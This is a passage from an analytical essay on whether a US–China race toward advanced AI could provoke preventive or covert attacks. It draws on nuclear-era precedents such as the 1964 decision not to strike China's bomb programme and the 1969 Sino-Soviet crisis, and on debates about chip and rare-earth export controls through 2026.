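The two Carnegie researchers are less confident about the short term. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, a country's nuclear forces will be exposed for periods, some of which the country might not be able to detect. China would see a network of sensors across the Pacific coming, because it would take years to build. But Beijing would observe no change if better software let American analysts find Chinese launchers in images they already had. Winter-Levy expects politics and bureaucracy to slow even a state with a sudden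 technical lead, since its armed forces would have to test the system and rewrite their plans. Lalwani wonders what a president would do if officials said an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president might not believe it, and would have no way to check before ordering an attack.

Timing therefore makes it easier to deter an attack by the laggard. A Chinese government that attacked an American AI programme before it matured would face American nuclear forces that AI had not yet weakened, and the full consequences of retaliation. An American government that already had AGI and wanted to stop China from getting it might believe it could limit China's response. This is another reason to take seriously Burdette and Demelash's finding about states that want to preserve a monopoly.

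Fearon thinks the transition could be dangerous even if states succeeded in protecting their forces, because a state that thought its forces were becoming vulnerable would build more of them and might keep them at higher readiness. He considers a planned first strike unlikely and sees a greater risk that, in a severe crisis, each side would come to fear that the other was about to strike. AI might calm such a crisis slightly if both sides were good at breaking into each other's military networks, since neither could then be sure that its own complex operations would work.

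### When leaders think survival is at stake

The sceptics' case depends on leaders being unwilling to risk nuclear war. Delaney replies that most governments put sovereignty above everything else and will take large risks to keep it. Fearon's own account of nuclear crises allows for this. He compares them to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more danger, so the state that cares most can prevail over a stronger one. A Chinese government that expected to lose its independence might accept more danger than an American one that wanted only to extend its lead.

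A leader who regards domination as equal in harm to nuclear war, and ignores the other costs of attacking, would find an attack worthwhile if it were more likely to avert domination than to cause a nuclear war. With the figures used above, a 31 per cent danger of domination and an even chance that the attack succeeds, the leader would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 15 per cent. China would accept a risk of 50 per cent in the earlier example of a contest of nerves, but there its leaders were sure of the danger and sure that they could prevent it. The sceptics' doubts greatly lower the acceptable risk, but it remains alarmingly high.

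The acceptable risk of nuclear war falls much further if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons. A country that kept a secure second strike might lose markets, influence and perhaps a war at its borders, but its rival could not occupy it or safely overthrow its government. If that made the loss a fifth as bad as nuclear war, the acceptable risk would fall to about 3 per cent. The dispute about preventive attack is therefore largely about whether leaders will trust their own deterrent.

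States have gone to war at worse odds. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor even though Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack, had warned the prime minister that he could promise success for only the first six months or a year of a war with the United States. Mueller cites this as an example of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders who faced a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly desperate. But Japan's leaders expected a long war that might end in a settlement, and the United States then had no weapon that could destroy Tokyo within an hour of their decision.

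Burdette and Demelash accept that leaders might "roll the iron dice", but only if they believed both that AGI was about to leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them and that they could prevent this by force without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. These beliefs are hard to hold together, because the more a government expected AGI to decide its rival's future, the more violently it should expect the rival to defend its programme. China could also wait and add warheads, hide its launchers better, steal models or offer a mutual slowdown. Each of these would reduce the danger with less risk than a missile attack on American soil.

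Covert sabotage is harder to rule out because an attacker might expect to avoid both blame and retaliation. In Root's simplest model, both countries choose it. Mueller thinks some attacks would certainly be too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, but neither side could know in advance exactly where the threshold for one lay. A government trying to stay below that threshold could misjudge its rival's reaction or do more damage than it intended.

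An open attack might be most likely during a war that began for some other reason. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reports that Iran struck Amazon's data centres after American and Israeli strikes had killed its supreme leader. There is no sign that Iran feared an approaching superintelligence. Delaney expects attacks on AI facilities in the United States to seem less outlandish if the two countries are already fighting over Taiwan. Mueller adds that either country might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or its armed forces. Both governments would by then already be running the risk of nuclear war that holds them back in peacetime.

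## What leaders did when a rival was close to a decisive weapon

Several governments have believed that a rival would soon have a weapon or army they could not match. Their decisions are some of the best evidence on whether fear of an AI lead would provoke an attack. The important details in each case are the shift in power the leaders feared, how certain it looked, whether the target could retaliate, and what the leaders decided and why.

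### Germany and Russia in 1914

In 1914, German leaders feared the gradual growth of Russian power. They had solid grounds for expecting Russia to become stronger, because they could count its soldiers and kilometres of railway track, but less reason to expect it to attack. In Copeland's account, they preferred to fight then rather than later, even though Russia could fight back at once and had France as an ally.

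This does not fit well with the earlier worked example, in which a rising state could keep the peace by offering concessions during a shift spread over six years. Russia had no comparable offer to make, and Germany had little reason to believe one. German leaders could also imagine winning, because a losing country then had no weapon that could destroy the winner's cities.

### The American atomic monopoly

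From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its leaders expected to lose this monopoly, though most thought it would last longer than it did. After the first Soviet test, in August 1949, they expected that the Soviet Union would be able to destroy American cities within some years. The historian Marc Trachtenberg used the phrase "wasting asset" in the title of his study of 1949 to 1954. A wasting asset loses value over time, so its owner has a reason to use it early.

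According to Gentile, who writes about postwar American air strategy, the idea of striking an enemy that seemed to threaten a strategic air attack became widespread in the United States. Leaders who advocated it were often cryptic because it offended an American ideal of never striking first. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly advocated a war for peace, and the government disowned his remarks.

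The Soviet Union could retaliate even before it had the bomb, because its army could advance into Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. NSC-68, a policy paper written for President Truman in 1950, considered and rejected deliberately starting a war, on the grounds that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that atomic bombing alone would not make Moscow surrender.

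The idea of preventive war returned under Dwight Eisenhower. In September 1953 he asked in a memorandum whether the duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. By the end of 1954 his administration's basic security policy rejected preventive war.

American leaders allowed a large and almost certain shift in power toward the Soviet Union, partly for moral reasons and partly because the bombs of 1950 could not have won a war quickly. A government that believed AI could disarm its rival would not have the second reason to hold back.

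### The alarm over China's bomb

A decade later American officials considered attacking a much weaker country, China, over its nuclear programme. Mao Zedong had ordered the programme in January 1955, during a crisis over islands in the Taiwan Strait, because he believed even a few weapons would raise China's prestige. The Soviet Union helped until 1959 but stopped before delivering a promised sample bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how American officials responded.

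President Kennedy feared that a Chinese nuclear test would cause political upheaval in Asia. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought the test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Officials expected Asian governments to draw closer to Beijing and loosen their ties with Washington, and some worried that India and Japan would build their own bombs. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the CIA director that Kennedy considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act.

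Kennedy reached this view before anyone had worked out in detail what a Chinese bomb would change. Nobody in the government prepared a comprehensive analysis during his first two years in office. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs predicted a "marked impact" on American security but didn't explain what it would be. A State Department report that year thought the effects would be more psychological than military.

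### What American intelligence got wrong

China built its nuclear plants in secret and far inland, often under code names. American satellites began photographing the country in August 1960, at first irregularly, and Taiwanese pilots flew American U-2 spy planes over it from 1961. The CIA and other agencies repeatedly estimated when China would test a bomb.

| Date of estimate | Expected date of the first test |
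|---|---|
| December 1960 | Most probably 1963 |
| April 1962 | Early 1963 at the soonest, but probably after 1963 |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at the soonest, or later in 1964 or 1965 |
| 26 August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | Within six to eight months |

China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964.

American analysts assumed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium, as earlier nuclear powers had. In 1963 they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it resembled a French one, and based their forecasts on how soon it could produce enough material. China was instead using uranium enriched at a plant in Lanzhou, which American aircraft had photographed as early as 1959. In 1963, when the Lanzhou plant was only months from making enough for a bomb, American officials thought the building had room for fewer than half the stages needed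 to reach weapons grade. Taiwan's intelligence services believed that the plant was already running, but nobody in Washington seems to have taken their report seriously.

In the autumn of 1963 the United States tried to have a Taiwanese pilot fly over Baotou with an infrared camera to learn whether the supposed reactor there was running, which would have made it too dangerous to bomb. The flight failed. The site was actually a plant that made uranium compounds, so a raid on Baotou alone would have left the plant that enriched them untouched.

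In August 1964 better satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, a site in China's western desert, but officials still disagreed about when China would test a nuclear bomb. The analysts concluded that the site could be ready within two months, but they did not expect a test that year because they estimated that China had too little plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that anyone would put up the tower without planning to use it soon. An agent had also reported that China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had told the president of Mali to expect a test in October.

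### The plans for an attack

China could not strike the United States, but it could attack Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported on ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from propaganda to sabotage, blockade and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, advised that overt force was "unrealistic". The chiefs saw strong prospects of retaliation and escalation if the United States acted alone, but thought China might give way quickly if the Soviet Union approved of the action.

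Kennedy therefore wanted Soviet help against the Chinese nuclear programme. He was willing to give up a planned NATO nuclear fleet to get it, and in July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He replied that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", and that those without such weapons shouted the loudest.

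In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington and proposed a commando raid on China's nuclear sites, using American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a place as distant as Baotou without the Chinese shooting down their aircraft. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in 1961, but the two governments agreed to set up a planning group. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan to bomb the sites with conventional weapons. The plan needed so many flights that the Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

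The most careful analysis came from Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff. His 1963 study, more than 200 pages long, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. Johnson reasoned that because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach America, Beijing would be very unlikely to use the bomb unless the mainland came under serious attack. Robert Komer, who worked for Bundy, saw at once that a cautious China gave Washington less reason to attack.

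In April 1964 Johnson compared American bombing, Taiwanese bombing, sabotage by agents inside China and an air drop of about 100 Taiwanese saboteurs as ways to destroy China's nuclear sites. He acknowledged that destroying them would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb and might keep Japan from following. But the United States might not have found all the sites, and a successful attack would delay China's bomb by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, with better air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan, and many governments would condemn an unprovoked attack.

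Johnson's 1963 study mattered as much as his doubts about the bombing. Suppose two officials both thought that China would certainly get the bomb and that an attack had an even chance of delaying it usefully. By the earlier calculation, an official who put the harm from a Chinese bomb at 100 would accept up to 50 in expected harm from attacking, while one who put it at 20 would accept only 10. If the expected harm from attacking were 30, the first would attack and the second would not, even though they agreed on every military detail.

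Some officials thought Johnson was too calm. Bundy and a colleague complained that a summary of his work "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens, of the government's arms-control agency, later argued that losing two or three great cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China.

### The decision to let China test

On 15 September 1964 Bundy, the secretaries of state and defence and the director of the CIA decided that they would rather let China test than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider an attack only if fighting with China broke out for another reason, and they wanted to approach Moscow once more. President Lyndon Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy, approved their recommendations the same day. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either the Soviet Union or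 the United States.

Burr and Richelson find several reasons for the decision. The president wanted above all to avoid a war with China, and he later limited the bombing of North Vietnam for the same reason. An election was weeks away, and he was campaigning as the candidate of peace. The Soviet refusal removed the condition that the Joint Chiefs had thought most important. Robert Johnson's conclusions had reached the president in a short summary, though it is unclear how much attention he paid to them. No one can know whether Kennedy, who had once imagined an "anonymous airplane" destroying the sites, would have chosen differently.

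Many of the fears proved exaggerated. China announced on the day of its test that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and it did not become more aggressive towards its neighbours. Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good. But US officials were alarmed again within months. In 1965 the US Navy predicted that China would have missile submarines in a few years, and senior navy officials proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

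### Soviet threats in 1969

Five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union threatened the nuclear sites that the United States had left alone. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) traces the crisis to Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in a border river. On 2 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers who had hidden there overnight ambushed a Soviet patrol. The Soviet Union had been building up forces along the border, and after invading Czechoslovakia in August 1968 it had claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries. Mao wanted to deter a Soviet attack by showing that China would fight. Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression, and a larger battle followed on 15 March.

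Border fighting caused the crisis, but China's nuclear arsenal made it more dangerous. National Security Archive (2001), an introduction to declassified American documents, describes Moscow as worried about China's nuclear potential. The shift Soviet leaders feared was more certain than the one Kennedy had feared, because China already had the bomb, but they were less sure what Mao meant to do with it.

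China could retaliate, mainly with conventional forces. Its leaders had little confidence in their small nuclear arsenal and relied on the size of their army and its readiness for a long war. About 59 Chinese divisions along the border, lightly armed and without motor transport, faced Soviet forces with far more tanks, artillery and aircraft. Gerson treats this as an unusual case of a state using conventional forces to deter a nuclear attack.

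Moscow combined offers to negotiate over the border with hints that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against Chinese nuclear facilities. At first Beijing dismissed the hints. On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters that Soviet officials had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China. Chinese leaders then took the danger seriously, and they agreed to talks when Moscow proposed them again a few weeks later.

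Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence, the use of a nuclear threat to make a rival do something rather than refrain from doing it. The success was modest, because China entered negotiations but kept its nuclear programme. It is still uncertain whether Moscow ever intended to attack.

The threat also led Mao and his deputy, Lin Biao, to suspect, on little evidence, that Moscow would use the talks as cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October the leadership had fled Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. These precautions, which Soviet leaders almost certainly did not want, greatly increased the chance of an accidental nuclear war.

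The 1969 Sino-Soviet crisis is the closest precedent for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which also depends on a rival believing explicit threats. Beijing ignored Moscow's open threats but believed the one it learned of from Washington, and then expected an attack at any moment. Gerson adds that the traditional Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, means to intimidate militarily, so an American warning meant as defensive might sound like coercion in Beijing.

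### Attacks on Iraq and Iran

The governments that bombed a rival's nuclear sites did so when the rival had no nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it started operating, even though any Iraqi bomb was years away. The target was a single building, and Iraq could not retaliate in a way that threatened Israel's existence.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had been enriching uranium for years but had not tested a weapon. The bombing did not settle the dispute, and by 1 March 2026, about eight months later, the two countries were at war with Iran again. Iran could retaliate with missiles and drones, as it did against Amazon's data centres, but not with nuclear weapons.

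| Case | Shift feared | How certain it looked | Could the target retaliate? | Decision and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia, 1914 | A Russian army too strong to beat | Expected within a few years | Yes, together with France | Accepted war, expecting to do worse later |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Loss of the atomic monopoly, then a Soviet ability to destroy American cities | Almost certain, though the date was not | Yes, in Western Europe and later with atomic bombs | No attack, because of moral objections and doubt that bombing would win |
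| United States and China, 1960–64 | Loss of influence in Asia and further spread of the bomb | The bomb was likely, but its date and effects were disputed | Yes, against Taiwan and American bases | No attack, to avoid war with China |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Growth of a hostile neighbour's arsenal, during a border conflict | China already had the bomb, but its aims were unclear | Yes, mainly with a very large army | Threats and talks, with the intention to attack still uncertain |
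| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | An Iraqi bomb | Years away and uncertain | Only with conventional weapons | Bombed the reactor before it was finished |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025–26 | An Iranian bomb | Enrichment was known, but Iran had tested no weapon | With missiles and drones, but not nuclear weapons | Bombed the nuclear sites, then fought again in 2026 |

### How often fear leads to an attack

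Three of these six cases led to an attack or a war, but that share is not a base rate for shifts in power, because these cases are famous because leaders thought seriously about attacking. Many other shifts have passed without an attack.

In 1995 the American political scientist Dan Reiter examined the record of pre-emptive wars and emphasised how rare they are. His finding covers only pre-emption in the strict sense, and a government that never pre-empts can still attack preventively, as Israel did at Osirak. His finding is therefore more reassuring about a sudden panic than about a planned strike on a data centre.

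Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and no rival bombed any of their nuclear sites before they had the bomb. This rough measure overstates how safe it is to build one, because any country that an attack stopped would not be among the nine. Still, several governments with bitter enemies, including Pakistan and North Korea, built the bomb without such an attack.

Among the six cases, the United States chose not to attack China in 1964, even though China did not yet have nuclear weapons. The attacks on nuclear sites that did take place were all against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. An attack by the United States or China on the other's AI programme would break that pattern, because both have nuclear weapons.

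### Where the comparison with AI holds

An outside government has to judge an AI programme, like a nuclear one, from what it can photograph, intercept or learn from spies. In 1964 American analysts had pictures of the right plant but misread them because they expected China to follow the same route to a bomb as other countries. Analysts of AI make a similar assumption, that a laboratory's computing power shows how far it has got. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised Washington in 2025 for much the same reason that China's uranium bomb had.

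The dispute between Kennedy's circle and Robert Johnson is also recurring over AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about an AGI race with China, in which participants debated how American security would suffer if China developed AGI first. How seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but destabilise a crisis depended on how valuable they thought it was to be first. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. Johnson spent months on the same question about the Chinese programme, but Kennedy, who had already publicly called that programme menacing, probably never saw his answer.

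Afterwards the Johnson administration used trade controls to keep advanced products from China's nuclear programme, and watched the programme by satellite. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China serve a similar purpose today. Such controls give a worried president an option short of war, but those of the 1960s did not stop China from testing a hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

An attack to slow a rival's AI development would probably gain less time than the attack American officials declined, which might have gained four or five years. On the earlier estimate, a country that lost all its AI chips could replace them in about nine months if deliveries continued. Even if a few months mattered in a close race, the attacker would risk a much larger war for a much shorter delay.

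### Where it breaks

Nuclear tests were hard to miss. The tower at Lop Nur gave the United States more than two months' warning of China's first test. This allowed the State Department to announce on 29 September 1964 that an explosion might be near, so that the news would have less effect. Eleven of the thirteen American stations able to detect the bomb's electromagnetic pulse did so. Aircraft collected debris on more than thirty flights, and within four days of the explosion American scientists knew that the bomb contained uranium.

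An AI system that crossed a dangerous threshold might leave no such trace. Rendall and colleagues add that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems through secret cyberattacks. With no test to wait for, a government would have no obvious deadline for an attack, which might make attacking less tempting, but it would also have no event that could prove its fears wrong.

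Sarah Kreps, in her own essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that most of the danger lies in this ambiguous period before AGI arrives, because it raises the risk of miscalculation. She argues that developing AGI faster could make the rivalry more stable by shortening this period. The Chinese case gives her some support. American officials drew up most of their plans while they were guessing about China's capability, and after the test senior officials saw an attack as viable only if China first committed a major act of aggression. But they had already decided against attacking a month before the test, when their intelligence was still badly wrong. They had changed their minds about how much a Chinese bomb mattered, which took time, and a faster race would leave less time for that. The Soviet threats of 1969 also came after China's capability was clear.

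Two rivals can understand a capability clearly and still not know how to behave once it exists. Gerson suggests that a new nuclear state goes through a "learning period" when it is unsure how much protection its weapons give. China was in its fifth year as a nuclear power when its leaders fled the capital in 1969. Rendall and colleagues point out that the superpowers took decades to work out procedures for managing nuclear danger, and that no counterpart exists for AI more advanced than people. Washington and Beijing would both be new to such AI at once, whereas the Soviet Union already had twenty years' experience with nuclear weapons in 1969.

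A few warheads made China harder to attack but could not disarm the United States, so Khrushchev and Robert Johnson could both reasonably expect a nuclear China to be cautious. The decisive lead in AI that people fear would make its owner more able to attack and its rival less able to retaliate, so the experience of 1964 gives less reason to expect restraint from a state with that lead.

Kennedy could also hope to join with the Soviet Union against China. Neither Washington nor Beijing has a partner of that kind today, because each is the other's main rival in AI. In each country, only the national government's cooperation would do much to restrain the AI programme.

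In 1964 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, yet the risk of fighting over Taiwan and of a wider war was enough to discourage an attack. China can now destroy American cities in retaliation, which should restrain an American president much more. But American officials in 1964 feared losing influence in Asia and did not expect a Chinese bomb to let Beijing dictate to Washington. A leader who expected AI to give a rival that power might accept dangers that they refused.

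## Whether dependence on foreign chips and minerals restrains or provokes

A government that fears a rival's AI can cut off the rival's supplies instead of attacking its laboratories. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and China has restricted exports of minerals that American factories need. Scholars disagree about whether this kind of dependence makes war more or less likely.

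### What trade does to the motive for war

Liberal theorists argue that trade keeps the peace because both partners would lose it by fighting. Realists answer that a state with foreign suppliers is vulnerable and may use force to secure what it needs. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay in *International Security*, finds considerable evidence for both views. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland tried to reconcile them with his trade expectations theory, which holds that dependence restrains leaders who expect trade to continue and provokes leaders who expect it to end.

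Copeland explains the idea with numbers in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a debate about the book. In his example, a state has a national income of 100 without foreign trade. Trade raises this to 110, and the state gives up some industries because it can import their products. If its partner then cuts it off, its income falls from 110 to 85, because it loses the gains from trade and must also rebuild those industries. Its true dependence is 25.

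Suppose a dependent state values peace at 110 if trade continues and 85 if trade is cut off, and expects 95 from taking what it needs by force. If it is sure that trade will continue, it has no reason to fight. If it puts the chance of continued trade at *q*, peace is worth 85 + 25*q*, which is more than 95 only when *q* is above 0.4. A state that had never traded would have 100 and would also stay at peace. In this example, the state with the most to lose from war and the state most likely to start one are equally dependent and differ only in their expectations about trade.

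These fears can reinforce themselves in what Copeland calls a trade-security spiral. A state that doubts its supplier tries to secure its supplies through political pressure or force. The supplier then sees that state as more dangerous and restricts trade further, which confirms the original doubt.

Copeland tested his theory on 40 periods of crisis or war among great powers between 1790 and 1991. He found that economic dependence mattered in 30 of them. His theory fitted almost all of those 30, while realism fitted about a third and liberalism a tenth. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, object that this method is biased against liberalism, because a list of conflicts leaves out wars that trade prevented. Benjamin Fordham similarly notes in the roundtable that the list omits the calm relations between Britain and the United States after their 1895–96 quarrel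 over Venezuela.

Morelli and Sonno measured dependence as the share of two countries' total imports that they buy from each other. Pairs with a higher share had fewer military disputes, which supports the liberal view that trade restrains conflict. But the effect weakened with distance, so it is a poor guide to the United States and China, which are separated by the Pacific. They also describe earlier work by Katherine Barbieri, who found that equal dependence lowered the risk of conflict while a large volume of trade raised it.

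Erik Gartzke argues that losing expected trade is still an ordinary opportunity cost, so Copeland's theory is less new than Copeland claims. Both accounts predict that a supplier weakens its leverage over a rival by convincing it that supplies are about to stop, and that prediction matters more here than how the theory is classified.

### The trading blocs of the 1930s

Many governments stopped expecting open trade after 1929. The United States raised its tariffs with the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930, and by 1933 the value of world trade had fallen by about two-thirds, partly because prices had collapsed. Britain and its dominions agreed at Ottawa in 1932 to favour one another's goods, and a group of countries tied their currencies to the pound. France led a smaller group that stayed on gold. Germany, short of foreign currency, arranged to swap its manufactures for food and raw materials from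 south-eastern Europe. Japan built a yen bloc out of its colonies of Korea and Taiwan and the parts of China it had conquered.

These blocs had very unequal resources. The British Empire and the United States controlled most of the world's oil, rubber and metals, or could buy them easily, while Germany and Japan could not supply their industries from the territory they held. In August 1936 Hitler ordered that the German economy be ready for war within four years, and set up a programme to make synthetic fuel and rubber. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Germany could be only partly self-sufficient and had to solve the problem by force by 1943–45 at the latest.

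But Hitler had already written in the 1920s, when trade was recovering, about conquering land in the east, so the later collapse of trade did not give him that aim. Dependence on Soviet supplies did not restrain him either. Under agreements signed in 1939 and 1940, the Soviet Union sent Germany large amounts of grain and oil, and the trains were still arriving when Germany invaded in June 1941.

Britain, France and the United States belonged to different currency blocs but never came close to fighting one another, and in 1936 they agreed to avoid competitive devaluations. Separate blocs were most dangerous where a government already wanted more territory and thought its own bloc could not support the country.

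### Japan and American oil

Japan had been fighting a war of conquest in China since 1937 and bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. Washington reduced exports to Japan in steps, starting with aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal in 1940. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, which put them within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt froze Japan's money in the United States on 26 July. Officials then refused to release any of it to pay for oil, and the shipments stopped. Britain and the Dutch joined the embargo.

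Japan had nearly 50 million barrels of oil in storage. Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor at the end of July 1941 that this would last two years, or 18 months if Japan went to war. By his figures, six more months of negotiation would have used a quarter of the oil and left enough for about 13 months of fighting. The Dutch East Indies produced more oil each year than Japan used. Japanese leaders expected the United States to intervene if they seized the colony, so they planned to cripple the American fleet first.

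Japan's leaders kept negotiating while their oil stocks shrank. A conference with the emperor on 6 September 1941 set a deadline of early October for a diplomatic settlement, and later meetings moved it to the end of November. Copeland counts three rounds of diplomacy and says that Japan turned decisively to war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not relent. He thinks Japanese leaders knew that their economy might eventually recover from the embargo, but feared that the United States and the Soviet Union, which had their own oil, would grow much stronger in the meantime.

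Japan's response to the American oil embargo is the best case for Copeland's theory, but it has two limits. Fordham points out that assassinations and other pressures had removed moderate Japanese politicians, and that different leaders might have accepted a smaller role for Japan. Copeland himself argues that Japan would have used restored oil supplies to invade the Soviet Union and that Roosevelt kept the embargo to prevent this, so on his account the embargo mainly affected whom Japan attacked.

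19FortyFive, an American defence website, describes an "eerie echo" between Japan in the late 1930s and China under American technology controls, though it adds that China is richer and has a far larger domestic economy. China is also not trying to finish a war of conquest, as Japan was. A navy burns its oil, but a data centre can run the same chips for years, so a chip embargo only keeps a country's computing power from growing as fast as its rival's. Chinese leaders could fear falling behind, as Japan's did, but they would not face a date when their computing power ran out.

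### American controls on chips

The Biden administration described its policy as a "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with military uses and open trade in the rest. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with CoCom, the Western export-control committee of the Cold War, notes that the controls then expanded dramatically. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

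The United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China and then loosened them. In April 2025 Washington began requiring licences for the chips that Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. That December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) describes as roughly six times as powerful as the H20, the chip Nvidia had made for China. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could sell China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips going to China, and Washington collected a 25 per cent tariff when they passed through the country.

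Some American officials hoped that access to an older Nvidia chip would slow China's efforts to make its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. This was a sensible way to use dependence as a restraint, because *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had warned that denying China chips would strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain without the United States.

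Beijing mostly declined the offer. In January 2026 it allowed three companies to order more than 400,000 chips, but Chinese buyers then held back, following official guidance. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. American regulators count an H200 as equal in processing power to an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would have raised China's total of about 2 million H100-equivalents by nearly a third.

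Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China but did not explain why. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes China's refusal of the chips to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) adds that officials worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States. Protecting Huawei's sales was probably a third motive. Whatever the mix of motives, Beijing would have had less reason to give up so much computing power if it had expected the supply to last.

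The day before, the Commerce Department had announced new restrictions on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Data centres that already have the chips must also seek permission before they start renting more than that to Chinese-owned companies. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures.

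Chinese customers once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which gave America's most valuable chip company a strong reason to oppose a break with China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive expects the new rule to have no effect on revenue, because other buyers are waiting. The liberal argument that trade restrains conflict relies on businesses that would lose from a conflict, but American companies selling advanced chips no longer have much to lose.

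### Chinese controls on minerals

China supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024, according to American government figures in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). Estimates of its share of rare earths vary. Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025) gives it about 69 per cent of output and 85 per cent of processing capacity, while Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) gives it 91 per cent of refining and 94 per cent of magnet production. Rare-earth magnets are used in missiles, aircraft, electric motors and hard drives.

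Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, soon after Washington tightened its chip controls. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. In October it extended its controls to exports from other countries, so that a foreign company would need Chinese permission to export a product if rare earths from China made up more than 0.1 per cent of it.

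Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, and within about two weeks both governments had suspended their newest measures for a year. Washington delayed its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* links the later approval of Nvidia's H200 chip to China's tightening of rare-earth supplies.

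The table shows the main controls as they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| Control | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese licences for foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
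| American case-by-case licences for the H200 | January 2026 | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| American limits on remote access to chips | November 2026 | In force since 19 November |

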